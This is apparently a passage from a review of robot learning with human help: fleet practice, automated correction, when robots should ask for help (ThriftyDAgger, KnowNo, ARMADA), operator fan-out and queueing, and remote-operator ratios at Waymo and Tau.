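If a robot drops a phone charger because it gripped the charger at an angle, the search may find another robot that recovered from the same awkward grip. The software uses the failure to identify where the policy needs practice, and uses the other robot's successful actions, never the failed ones, as examples to copy.

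The amount of extra practice depends on how often a problem recurs. Each successful action starts with a weight of 0.5. Whenever a failure triggers a search, the software multiplies all weights by 0.88, then adds 1 to the weight of any action that lies wholly inside a matching stretch. After one search, a matching action has a weight of 1.44 and any other action has 0.44, so the policy trains on the matching action about three times as often. If five searches in a row match the same action, the ratio is about 16 to one. When the problem stops occurring, the extra weight fades.

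Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. Policies trained on data from the largest fleets succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of trials.

| Task | After expert training | Smallest fleet tested | Largest fleet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
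| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

On all five tasks, the trained robots also outperformed six human operators who steered the same kind of robot, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Corrections from those operators would probably make the finished policy worse.

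In every task, practice with the smallest fleet made the policy worse than it had been when the experts finished. Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so a small fleet collected less experience. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had too few successes to match the variety of failures. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method, which searches for relevant successes, reached 86.7 per cent, but a version that practised on all successes equally reached only 64.2 per cent, well below its starting point. To improve through practice, robots need both a large supply of successes and a way to find the relevant ones.

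People also still had a lot of work to do. During one day of training with 96 robots, operators labelled attempts, reset the workstations and watched for danger. The fleet completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and each needed a label before the software could use it. The robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Labelling takes less skill than steering a robot through a difficult grip, so this is progress, but the work still grows with the number of robots.

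### Replacing the corrector with software

Another way to phase out human correction is to automate it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, studied why operators had to step in during HIL-SERL training. Sometimes the arm hovered around one spot, or the policy kept moving it away from the target because its estimates of the value of its actions were wrong. At other times an obstacle was in the way, or the arm jammed against the object. Detecting these problems takes little human judgement.

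Their system, AutoSERL, handles them with rules based on a single demonstration. It tracks a section of the recorded path that moves forward as the robot works. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the software steers it back towards a point further along the path. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the software moves it to a safe position and replays the recorded contact. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of these interventions, the software switches them off, because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task.

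After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL inserted a plug in all 50 trials. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no corrections had no successes after the same training time. AutoSERL reached full success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. But Liu and colleagues ran these comparisons without varying the starting conditions, and people still supplied the rewards by hand and chose the recovery points on the path. AutoSERL's rules also suit a narrow range of tasks, in which the robot brings an object it is holding to a single target.

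Another weakness of fixed rules is that the help a robot needs changes as it improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this with a system that learns when and how to intervene. At each decision, the system can leave the policy in control, guide the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. It estimates the reward from each choice and subtracts a penalty for using help and for taking a long time.

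A system like this could easily come to rely on the ready-made program and never test whether the policy had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make it withhold help at intervals. These unaided periods get longer if the robot makes enough progress without straying too far, and shorter if it strays. Human teachers could use a similar test. Whenever the student in Senft and colleagues' classroom study blocked a valid suggestion, she lost a chance to see how the robot would have managed without her.

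On five tasks, UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67 per cent success with 0.77 per cent human intervention. In the same tests, HIL-SERL reached 83.67 per cent success with 54.03 per cent intervention, and AutoSERL reached 73.67 per cent with 14.29 per cent intervention. The difference was largest in towel folding, where UniIntervene++ succeeded in 85 per cent of trials with no human intervention, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 75 per cent with 76.57 per cent intervention. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety measure outside the learning system, though on these figures people hardly used it.

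Both systems still rely on human knowledge in training, since people have to provide the demonstration and define the reward. The software takes over the tiring work of watching for hours to see when the robot needs correcting.

### Giving instructions instead of corrections

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a robot in a new home could skip the correction stage. The researchers connected a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general model that interprets images and text. The model directs the robot by choosing from a library of skills such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. It had no training data from the kitchen where the robot worked, and the researchers trained no new policy.

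The robot first explores the kitchen and records it. The model uses the recordings to build a three-dimensional replica that helps it keep track of things out of view. A person then gives an instruction. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In another, someone said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over. If a skill fails, the model receives the result and can choose another action.

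Huh and colleagues show these two tasks without giving success rates, so the project is evidence that such a robot is possible, but not that it is reliable. Someone also had to build the skills beforehand. But the earlier systems need hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn one job, while this one starts a new job from a sentence. The person now tells the robot what they want instead of showing it how to act.

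### Tasks with and without an agreed test of success

The main objection to phasing people out is that most of these successes depend on an agreed way to tell success from failure. Yu and colleagues use precise rules that any operator can apply with the same result. A flower-arranging robot fails if it moves the vase by more than 2 centimetres, and a phone-packing robot fails if it stalls for more than 8 seconds or misses the same object three times in a row.

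An engineer can replace the person who corrects a box-folding robot with any person or program that can recognize a finished box. "Feed me the way I like" has no such test, because only the user can settle whether they enjoyed being fed. If a caregiver thinks the bite went well and the user doesn't, the user is right. For example, a fork can arrive at the right height and speed but at the wrong moment, because the user was about to speak.

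The two kinds of task overlap because some personal preferences can be turned into tests, and the robot may then not need a person to keep correcting it. Amin and colleagues, for instance, trained a robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, though another household might want it facing down. Once the researchers had chosen a rule, the robot learned, without corrections or new demonstrations, to satisfy it in 97 per cent of trials.

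The difficulty is the number of attempts required. Amin and colleagues used two rounds of 600 for the collar. A person who eats three meals of 40 bites a day would take ten days to supply 1,200 bites, and would have to rate every one and sit through many bad ones. Pooling experience across a fleet solves this problem for packing phones, since everyone wants the same result. But users of a feeding robot may disagree about which bites are successful, so a shared collection of "successful" bites would mix slow approaches with fast ones. Engineers could separate the data by user, but that would in effect leave each user with a fleet of one robot, and Yu and colleagues' method did worst with its smallest fleets.

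One reply is that language can supply the missing test. A user who says "slow down near my mouth" gives the robot a standard to check its speed against, without having to rate any bites. Jenamani and colleagues' feeding arm already changes its settings in response to remarks like this, and *HomeBody* suggests that general models can act on much looser requests. This reply seems right for any preference that people can put into words. But part of the objection still holds, because the user has to say what counts as success, and say it again when the answer changes. People may also find it hard to describe in advance what they only notice when it goes wrong.

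A bolder reply is that an AI judge could decide whether the robot did well. The evidence is encouraging for tasks that already have a clear test of success. Luo and colleagues' classifiers were generally more than 95 per cent accurate, which was enough to train robots that then succeeded every time. RECAP's second network can identify when an attempt starts to go wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Ghasemipour and colleagues that predicts how many steps remain in a task. It uses these predictions as rewards and to detect success, so a fleet of robots can practise with limited human supervision.

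Even a judge that is 95 per cent accurate can mislead a robot. Suppose a new policy succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about successes and failures alike. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would correctly approve 95 successes and wrongly approve 45 failures, so nearly a third of the rewarded attempts would be failures. The robot may then learn whatever those failures have in common. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by collecting extra examples of the classifier's mistakes, which again required someone who knew the right answer. Yu and colleagues still had people provide the labels, even though they had 96 robots that needed them.

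Personal preferences pose a deeper problem for an AI judge. Luo and colleagues' classifier learned what a correctly inserted memory card looks like from examples that a person had sorted, but anyone could have sorted them. A judge of meals would need examples sorted by the user it serves. Without them, it would have to rely on what most people like, or on signs such as whether the user ate the food. If a user who loves hot sauce ate a plain meal, the judge would then count each bite as a success, and the robot would get better at serving plain food. An AI judge trained on the user's own answers would avoid this mistake, but only while those answers remained true.

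## The case for robots that ask only when they need help

The middle view, between keeping users involved and phasing people out, treats human attention as a limited resource. The robot works alone until it needs help enough to justify interrupting a person, so it needs a way to judge when that is.

### When a question is worth its cost

A robot should ask when the loss it expects from acting alone is greater than the cost of interrupting. If p is the chance of failure, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of a question, it should ask when

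p × L > c

If a failure is 10 times as bad as a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. A fork hitting the user's teeth could be 100 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. If a question is three times as bad as usual because it interrupts a conversation, the threshold for an ordinary failure rises to 30 per cent. The threshold also rises if repeated questions annoy people.

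This rule assumes that help always prevents failure. If the robot would still fail 8 per cent of the time with help, asking reduces its chance of failure by 8 percentage points less than the rule assumes, so the threshold for asking rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used records of 134 simulated runs to train a robot to call for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to get it moving. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking the labels on its photographs. They received 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session with a simple alarm that went off when the robot stood still or found no new ground for about ten seconds. With the learned rule, they received 10.7 alerts and reported less workload, and the robot covered more ground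 (678 square metres against 596). They did worst with no alerts, because they had to notice every problem themselves.

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of the rule to a feeding arm that can ask its user how to pick up a piece of food. The software compares a pessimistic estimate for its top-ranked fork motion with an optimistic estimate for the runner-up. It asks the user when the runner-up's estimate is higher by more than the predicted burden of a question. To predict that burden, the researchers had 106 people answer a robot's questions online, some of them while adding numbers or transcribing a video.

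Nineteen people, including one with a mobility limitation, then tried the arm with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The arm usually asked only about the banana, which is soft and slips off the fork. It succeeded 26 per cent more often than an arm that never asked, and the change in users' workload was 47 per cent lower than with an arm that always asked.

### Novelty, risk and a budget of interruptions

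The hardest part of the rule to estimate is usually p. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two warning signs, the first of which is novelty. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and measures how far the copies' actions differ. If the copies would send the fork in different directions, the situation is probably unlike anything in the demonstrations.

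The second sign is risk. A separate network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its present position, and the risk is one minus that estimate. Novelty alone would miss familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as Hoque and colleagues' example of moving a utensil close to a person's mouth.

The robot calls for help if either measure passes its threshold. The supervisor only has to choose a budget for help, such as 1 per cent of time steps. The software then sets each threshold so that this share of the situations the robot has already met would pass it. Once a person takes over, they keep control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below its median. The test for returning control is stricter than the test for calling for help, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

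In simulation, the trained robot threaded a ring over a peg without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for human-gated DAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced this to 49. During training, people intervened less often than with the human-gated method (0.88 times per episode against 1.49), but each intervention lasted longer and they carried out about twice as many actions overall. The method therefore saves effort mainly when switching attention is harder than carrying out the actions. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, against 10 for the human-gated method. It also did best when ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game.

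However, a budget differs from the ask-or-act rule because it ranks situations from best to worst without accounting for how bad the worst ones are. A poor robot may therefore call for help hardly more often than an excellent one, which will still call in its worst 1 per cent of moments. The method also relies on both estimates being accurate, as *Physical AI* points out. When Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tried the method on real robots in *Reward-DAgger*, it often called for help during attempts that were going well.

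### Asking when progress stops

Li and colleagues monitor the task instead of the policy. A general-purpose model estimates how much of the task is complete from the camera images and the instruction. The robot calls for help if this estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or if the estimate stops rising for a while. The same settings worked on eight tasks and did not need adjusting as the policy improved. After two rounds of corrections on four real tasks, the robot succeeded alone in 80, 40, 45 and 90 per cent of trials, compared with 55, 25, 50 and 80 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

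The drawback is that the robot asks only after something has started to go wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before asking, and that this makes the method a poor fit for high-risk settings. The delay doesn't matter when a robot is stacking blocks, but a robot holding a fork near someone's face needs to ask earlier.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes a robot that learns by practice and asks for human feedback only if its progress worsens by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. Each query uses part of a fixed budget and starts a waiting period in which the robot can't ask again.

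Muraleedharan and J H tested the progress rule on a simulated arm learning to pick up a cube, with an idealised "oracle" in place of a person. The arm reached 100 per cent success using 13.2 per cent of the feedback budget, about half the 26.6 per cent used by an arm that asked at every step. Without any feedback, the success rate was 61 per cent. But an arm that asked at random moments also reached 100 per cent, using only 12.6 per cent of the budget. They explain that the task was so simple that almost any moment was a good one to ask. The experiment shows that half the feedback was enough, but gives little reason to think that the progress rule caused the reduction.

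### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Robots also need help when they don't know what a person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's record on past cases to set how many options to keep open in a new one.

Suppose a user tells a feeding arm "some fruit, please" and the plate holds banana, melon and strawberries. The method works as follows:

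1. Before the robot goes into use, engineers collect N past cases and label each with the correct answer. The language model gives every option y in a case x a probability f(x, y).
2. Each case gets a score of 1 − f(x, correct answer). A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little probability.
3. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate, ε. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
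4. In a new case, the model proposes several actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". It keeps every option that passes the threshold:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}

5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

With 19 past cases and an error rate of 15 per cent, the cutoff is the 17th score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.80, every option with a probability of at least 0.20 passes. Suppose the model gives banana a probability of 0.55, melon 0.30, strawberries 0.10 and "not listed" 0.05. Banana and melon pass, so the arm asks, "Banana or melon?"

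The method guarantees that

P(correct answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 17 in 20, or 85 per cent, chance of being among the lowest 17. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model produces high scores, which let more options through and lead to more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the system still met its target but needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent.

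The argument fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones. If the arm moves to another household, or its user's tastes change, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Methods discussed later, which adjust the threshold as feedback changes, are meant to handle this. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a robot could meet an 85 per cent target by being right nearly always about clear requests and only half the time about vague ones.

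Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of choosing a correct plan 85 per cent of the time. It chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked for help. But it completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover such failures, and it assumes that people answer correctly. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It came within a point of its 75 per cent target, but it asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. When instructions are vague, this approach may still require help with nearly every task.

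*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to cover what the robot can do. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above". If one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do.

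Making this distinction saves people effort because answering a question is much easier than steering an arm. When the robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people intervened for 6 per cent of each run on average, compared with 10 per cent for human-gated DAgger and 16 per cent for a method that asked whenever copies of the policy disagreed. These figures count each question as a single step of human control, so they hold only if answering a question takes no more effort than that.

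### Robots that are confidently wrong

A robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, which is a serious problem for the middle view. Copies of a policy that learned from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example from simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned right, a human expert saw the need to step in, but the measure of disagreement gave no warning. Later, it triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could handle.

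Conformal prediction reduces overconfidence but can't remove it. A success target of 85 per cent allows 15 failures in 100 cases. If the robot asks for help in 67 of the 100, as KnowNo did in the kitchen, all 15 failures could be among the 33 in which it acted alone. It would then be wrong in 45 per cent of the cases where it seemed sure.

One remedy is to use human interventions to teach a robot when to ask for help. In Cai and colleagues' method, an expert first supervises the robot and intervenes freely. A network then learns to predict when the expert would step in, based on how far the robot's action differs from the expert's. As the robot's actions get closer to the expert's, it asks for help less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in learning efficiency and in the burden of human takeovers.

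Yuan and colleagues address a different cause of overconfidence. If a user says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole, a model that picks the best description will choose "right" with high confidence, although the user may be left-handed. They have the model list what the user might mean before it looks at the options, so that "none of the above" keeps a reasonable probability.

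These remedies work less well for preferences. When the arm serves only plain food to the user who loves hot sauce, every bite succeeds and nobody takes control, so none of the warning signs appears. A robot can still find such mistakes by asking a few questions at random, however confident it is. If an arm checks 2 per cent of its choices over 120 bites a day, it will make about 20 checks in eight days, which is a small burden on the user. If one in ten of its confident choices is wrong, those checks have an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one mistake.

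### Letting people interrupt before a mistake

People can also catch mistakes that the robot doesn't suspect, provided they can see what it is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system that shows them. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next second and a half in the room and updates it every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm. The policy keeps planning in the background, and the operator lets go once its plan looks acceptable.

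Each takeover gives the software pairs of movements that start from the same position. The first is the movement the policy planned and the operator rejected, and the second is the one the robot made instead. Training makes the policy favour the second over the first, using the same logistic formula as learning from choices. With only five episodes of correction for each task and setting, PHIL achieved an average success rate of 70.3 per cent with one type of policy, compared with 44.0 per cent for human-gated DAgger. With another type, the rates were 76.9 per cent for PHIL and 57.8 per cent for DAgger.

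With preference training, the preview helped on all four tasks, and success at towel folding rose from 36 to 68 per cent. When the researchers trained policies simply to copy the corrections, those made with the preview were better than ordinary ones on two tasks, equal on one and worse on one, so the preview alone doesn't explain the gain. Corrections made before a mistake also taught the robot fewer unnecessary recovery movements, because it saw fewer examples of someone repairing an error.

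PHIL's robot never asks for anything and its operator has to watch throughout, so it doesn't save attention the way the middle view is meant to. But it does show how to make the freedom to interrupt more useful. Few people would want to wear a headset while eating, but a feeding arm could announce its next move or show it on a tablet.

### Who decides what the robot asks

A robot that chooses which questions to ask also chooses what the user gets to decide, even if it judges its own uncertainty perfectly. In the fruit example, the arm offered only banana or melon because strawberries and "an option not listed here" both fell below the threshold. A user who wanted strawberries, or wanted to stop eating and talk, would find neither choice on the screen.

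Designers also choose the numbers in the ask-or-act rule. If they treat unwanted sauce as a trivial loss, the arm will never ask about it, even if sauce is what the user cares about most. The estimate of how demanding a question will be matters just as much. In Banerjee and colleagues' online study, people with mobility limitations and therapists simulating them found questions slightly more demanding than other people did. In a simulation, software using predictions based on this group alone asked questions about 33 per cent of foods, compared with 87 per cent when the predictions were based on everyone else. The average chance that an attempt would succeed was also lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.67. A robot that tries to spare disabled users effort could thus give them less say and a worse meal. Yet the participant with multiple sclerosis who used the real arm reported little burden even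 when it always asked.

Part of the solution is to let users list the subjects on which the robot must always ask and those on which it never should. The man who tested a feeding arm at home would probably have wanted it to always ask about its resting positions and never about its model of obstacles. "Something else" and "stop" should stay on the screen even when the robot assigns them a low probability. ThriftyDAgger already lets the supervisor set the number of interruptions, but not their subject.

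The other part is to combine the robot's questions with the user's freedom to interrupt. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the people supervising the Spot robot relied mainly on what they saw, such as the robot slowing down or returning to places it had already covered. They found its alerts most useful when they were busy with the photographs. Questions and interruptions complement each other well when trouble is visible. They work less well when the user can't see a decision, such as the robot's conclusion that the user prefers plain food, unless the robot also shows what it has decided without asking.

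## How many robots one person can support

A robot that asks for help needs someone free to answer. Human help adds little to the cost of each robot if one person can look after 50, but if one person can look after only two, it may be cheaper to have people do the job themselves. If correction is phased out, robots need operators only during training, but under the other two views, someone must be available for as long as the robots run.

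### The fan-out formula

Suppose a robot works alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of a person's time. Each cycle lasts N + I minutes and takes up I minutes of the person's attention, so one person can serve at most

(N + I) / I

robots. With 9 minutes alone and 1 minute of help, the limit is 10. Cutting the help to 30 seconds would raise it to 19, and so would teaching the robot to work alone for twice as long.

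*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) introduced this formula and called the result "fan-out". The paper defines N as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. A robot that someone steers by remote control has an N close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that a longer N isn't always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, so its fan-out rises even though it gets no more done. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run for hours, but writing them may take more time than it saves.

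A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on simulated search robots. They first measured N by leaving a robot alone until it stopped making progress, but this consistently overestimated how long people would leave it. Users redirected robots heading for a dead end, and set short-term goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. N therefore depends on the person as well as the robot.

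I is not fixed either. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows, and remembering takes longer as their situations become more varied. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of the total, so a better joystick would help little in supervising many robots.

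### Why the real number is lower

Even if N and I stay the same, the limit of 10 assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. In practice two robots may get stuck together, and one has to wait. A standard queueing model shows how much this costs. It assumes that each running robot is equally likely to need help at any moment, that the length of each intervention varies randomly around an average of I, and that one operator answers requests in order. With K robots, the chance that n of them have stopped is

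P(n) = P(0) × K! / (K − n)! × (I / N)ⁿ

where P(0) takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

For 10 robots with N = 9 minutes and I = 1 minute, the probability that the operator is idle, P(0), is 0.168. The operator is therefore busy 83 per cent of the time and answers 0.83 requests a minute. Each answer gives a robot another 9 minutes of work on average, so an average of 0.83 × 9 = 7.5 robots are running at any time. If the robots took perfect turns asking for help, nine would be running.

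| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Robots running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

Going from 10 robots to 15 adds only 1.3 running robots, because the others mostly wait for help. With five robots, the operator is idle more than half the time, yet a robot that asks for help still waits half a minute on average. That delay is easier to accept in a warehouse than when a robot arm stops while feeding someone.

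Switching between robots lengthens the queue. If the operator needs 30 seconds to understand each new situation before helping, the formula's limit drops from 10 robots to 7. An operator with 10 robots would then keep an average of only 5.7 running, and the average wait would rise to 5.2 minutes.

Robots wait less time for help when operators share them. If two operators each handle their own 10 robots, the average wait is 2.0 minutes. If they answer requests from all 20 together, it falls to 1.4 minutes, because one can help while the other is busy. This is a strong reason for companies to put operators in one centre instead of assigning each of them a few robots.

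### Fleet-DAgger and the return on human effort

When several robots need help, somebody or something has to decide which goes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for robots that share a policy and learn from the help they get. Their measure of success, return on human effort, is

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The experiments measured reward as the number of completed tasks and human time in hundreds of time steps. If 10 people help 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks using 499 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 500 = 1. If the robots complete the same tasks with 249 units of human time, the return is 2.

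Their best method usually sends people first to robots that have stopped and need a reset, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of failing. At the start, while the policy is still poor, it instead leaves stopped robots idle and has people teach the others, since a robot that gets a reset will probably fail again.

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. Their method had the most completions on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. But the supervisors were equally skilled computer programs that assessed every situation perfectly and switched between robots instantly. The simulation therefore left out much of what Olsen and Wood had found limits real people.

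With four real robot arms and two people helping over the internet, the method still outperformed the alternatives, but only slightly. The robots had to push a block to a target, often with several equally good pushes available. The people chose among these arbitrarily, so the policy looked uncertain even when it needed no help. The experiment is useful mainly as an early demonstration that choosing which robot to help affects how well a fleet learns.

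### How ARMADA detects failure

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a more practical system for real robots. The constant watching that Sirius requires limits fan-out to about one. ARMADA replaces the watching with a failure detector:

1. Operators record 50 demonstrations of a task. The policy's vision network turns each moment into a list of numbers that describes what the robot sees.
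2. While the robot works, the software describes its run so far in the same way and compares it with every demonstration.
3. For each demonstration, the software finds the cheapest way to match the moments of the run to the moments of the demonstration. Matching two similar moments costs little and matching two different ones costs a lot.
4. The lowest total among the demonstrations becomes the robot's failure score. A high score means that the run doesn't resemble any successful example.
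5. If the score passes a threshold, the robot asks for help. The software sets the threshold from the scores of earlier successful runs, for example at a level that 95 per cent of them stayed below.

The matching technique in step 3 is called optimal transport. Here μᵢⱼ is the share of the match that pairs moment i of the demonstration with moment j of the run, and cᵢⱼ is how different those two moments are. The total mismatch is the sum of μᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ over all pairs. Every moment of the run counts equally, and so does every moment of the demonstration. Because the score covers the whole run, one odd camera image has little effect on it.

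Each request goes into a queue, and the software gives the oldest one to an idle operator. This is simpler than Fleet-DAgger's ranking, but it ignores urgency. A robot that had dropped a towel would get help before one about to tip over a glass if its request had arrived a second earlier.

An operator can't fix some failures by steering the robot's arm, such as when it has knocked over a cup of marbles. ARMADA therefore returns the robot to its position at the last moment when its failure score was at most a fifth of the current one, while a person restores the scene. The operator then shows the robot what to do from there.

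### What ARMADA achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the system on pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report nearly 95 per cent accuracy in detecting failures, more than 20 per cent better than the best earlier method. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a warning and the share of successful runs that did not. In a further comparison, the detector scored 94.5 per cent on the marbles but only 80.2 per cent on the mug. These figures are hard to reconcile with the four-task average, since perfect scores on the other two tasks would raise the average only to 93.7 per cent.

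After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they measured the rate by time or by episodes. ARMADA started from a higher rate because moving robots back created extra work for people, so its rate had more room to fall. Its success rate rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. Sirius hardly improved at hanging mugs because dropped mugs often landed on their sides, where even the operators struggled to pick them up.

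Much of this advantage came from letting people restore the scene, and policies improved noticeably less when people couldn't do this. That matters for scale because an operator can steer an arm from another city, but someone in the room has to gather up the marbles. Yu and colleagues consider human resets a temporary solution and hope robots will learn to reset their own workspaces.

Only one experiment used several robots at once, with three folding towels among different distractions. In 20-minute sessions, the three robots produced more than twice as much correction data as one robot, and the policy got better at folding towels in a new setting. Three robots are too few to show how long the queue for human help would become with 30, but the experiment shows that with a detector, people don't have to watch every robot, which is necessary for any larger fleet.

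### False alarms in large fleets

ARMADA raised one false alarm because a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug, which it then hung successfully. Such a mistake wastes a few seconds with one robot, but with many it can also delay help for a robot that really is stuck. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) had already criticised the fan-out formula for ignoring false alarms.

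As robots improve, a larger share of the warnings are false. In the marble task, the detector gave a warning in 97.8 per cent of failed runs and 8.7 per cent of successful ones. If a robot succeeds half the time, 100 runs produce about 49 correct warnings and four false ones, but if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, they produce about five correct warnings and eight false ones. A company can run a large fleet with few operators only once its robots usually succeed, and by then most of the warnings will be false.

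A fleet of 100 such robots, each making 10 attempts an hour, would produce about 83 false alarms and 49 real warnings an hour, or more than two interruptions a minute. Operators might start to dismiss warnings without checking them properly. The company could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more failures or notice them later, and Yu and colleagues already list slow detection as a weakness.

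### Paid operators in 2026

Self-driving taxis provide the clearest figures on how many machines a company's staff can support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A car sends the assistants a question when it needs information, and its software can reject the answer. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously.

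We can't tell from that ratio how often the cars ask for help. Seventy people on duty around the clock have about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can use at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. The true figure could be much lower. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out N or I, or tell whether a better ratio comes from cars needing less help or from assistants being busier.

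The ratio also depends on what the staff do. Waymo's assistants give advice, but Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Advice can also cause harm. The same report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Regulators can also set the ratio. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of worries about taxi drivers' jobs, but later relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

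Home robots are much further from letting one person support many machines. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean homes for $30 an hour, in a pilot that CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes as open to 1,000 households. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the company usually sends two robots, each operated by a person at a central location with help from AI. A visit can therefore occupy two operators, as many people as sending two human cleaners would.

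Tau expects this to change. It uses data from the cleanings to train more independent robots, and a co-founder said the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). By November, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. A reporter's first visit ended early after the robot kept stalling. The co-founder blamed the stalls on heat shutting down the remote operator's equipment.

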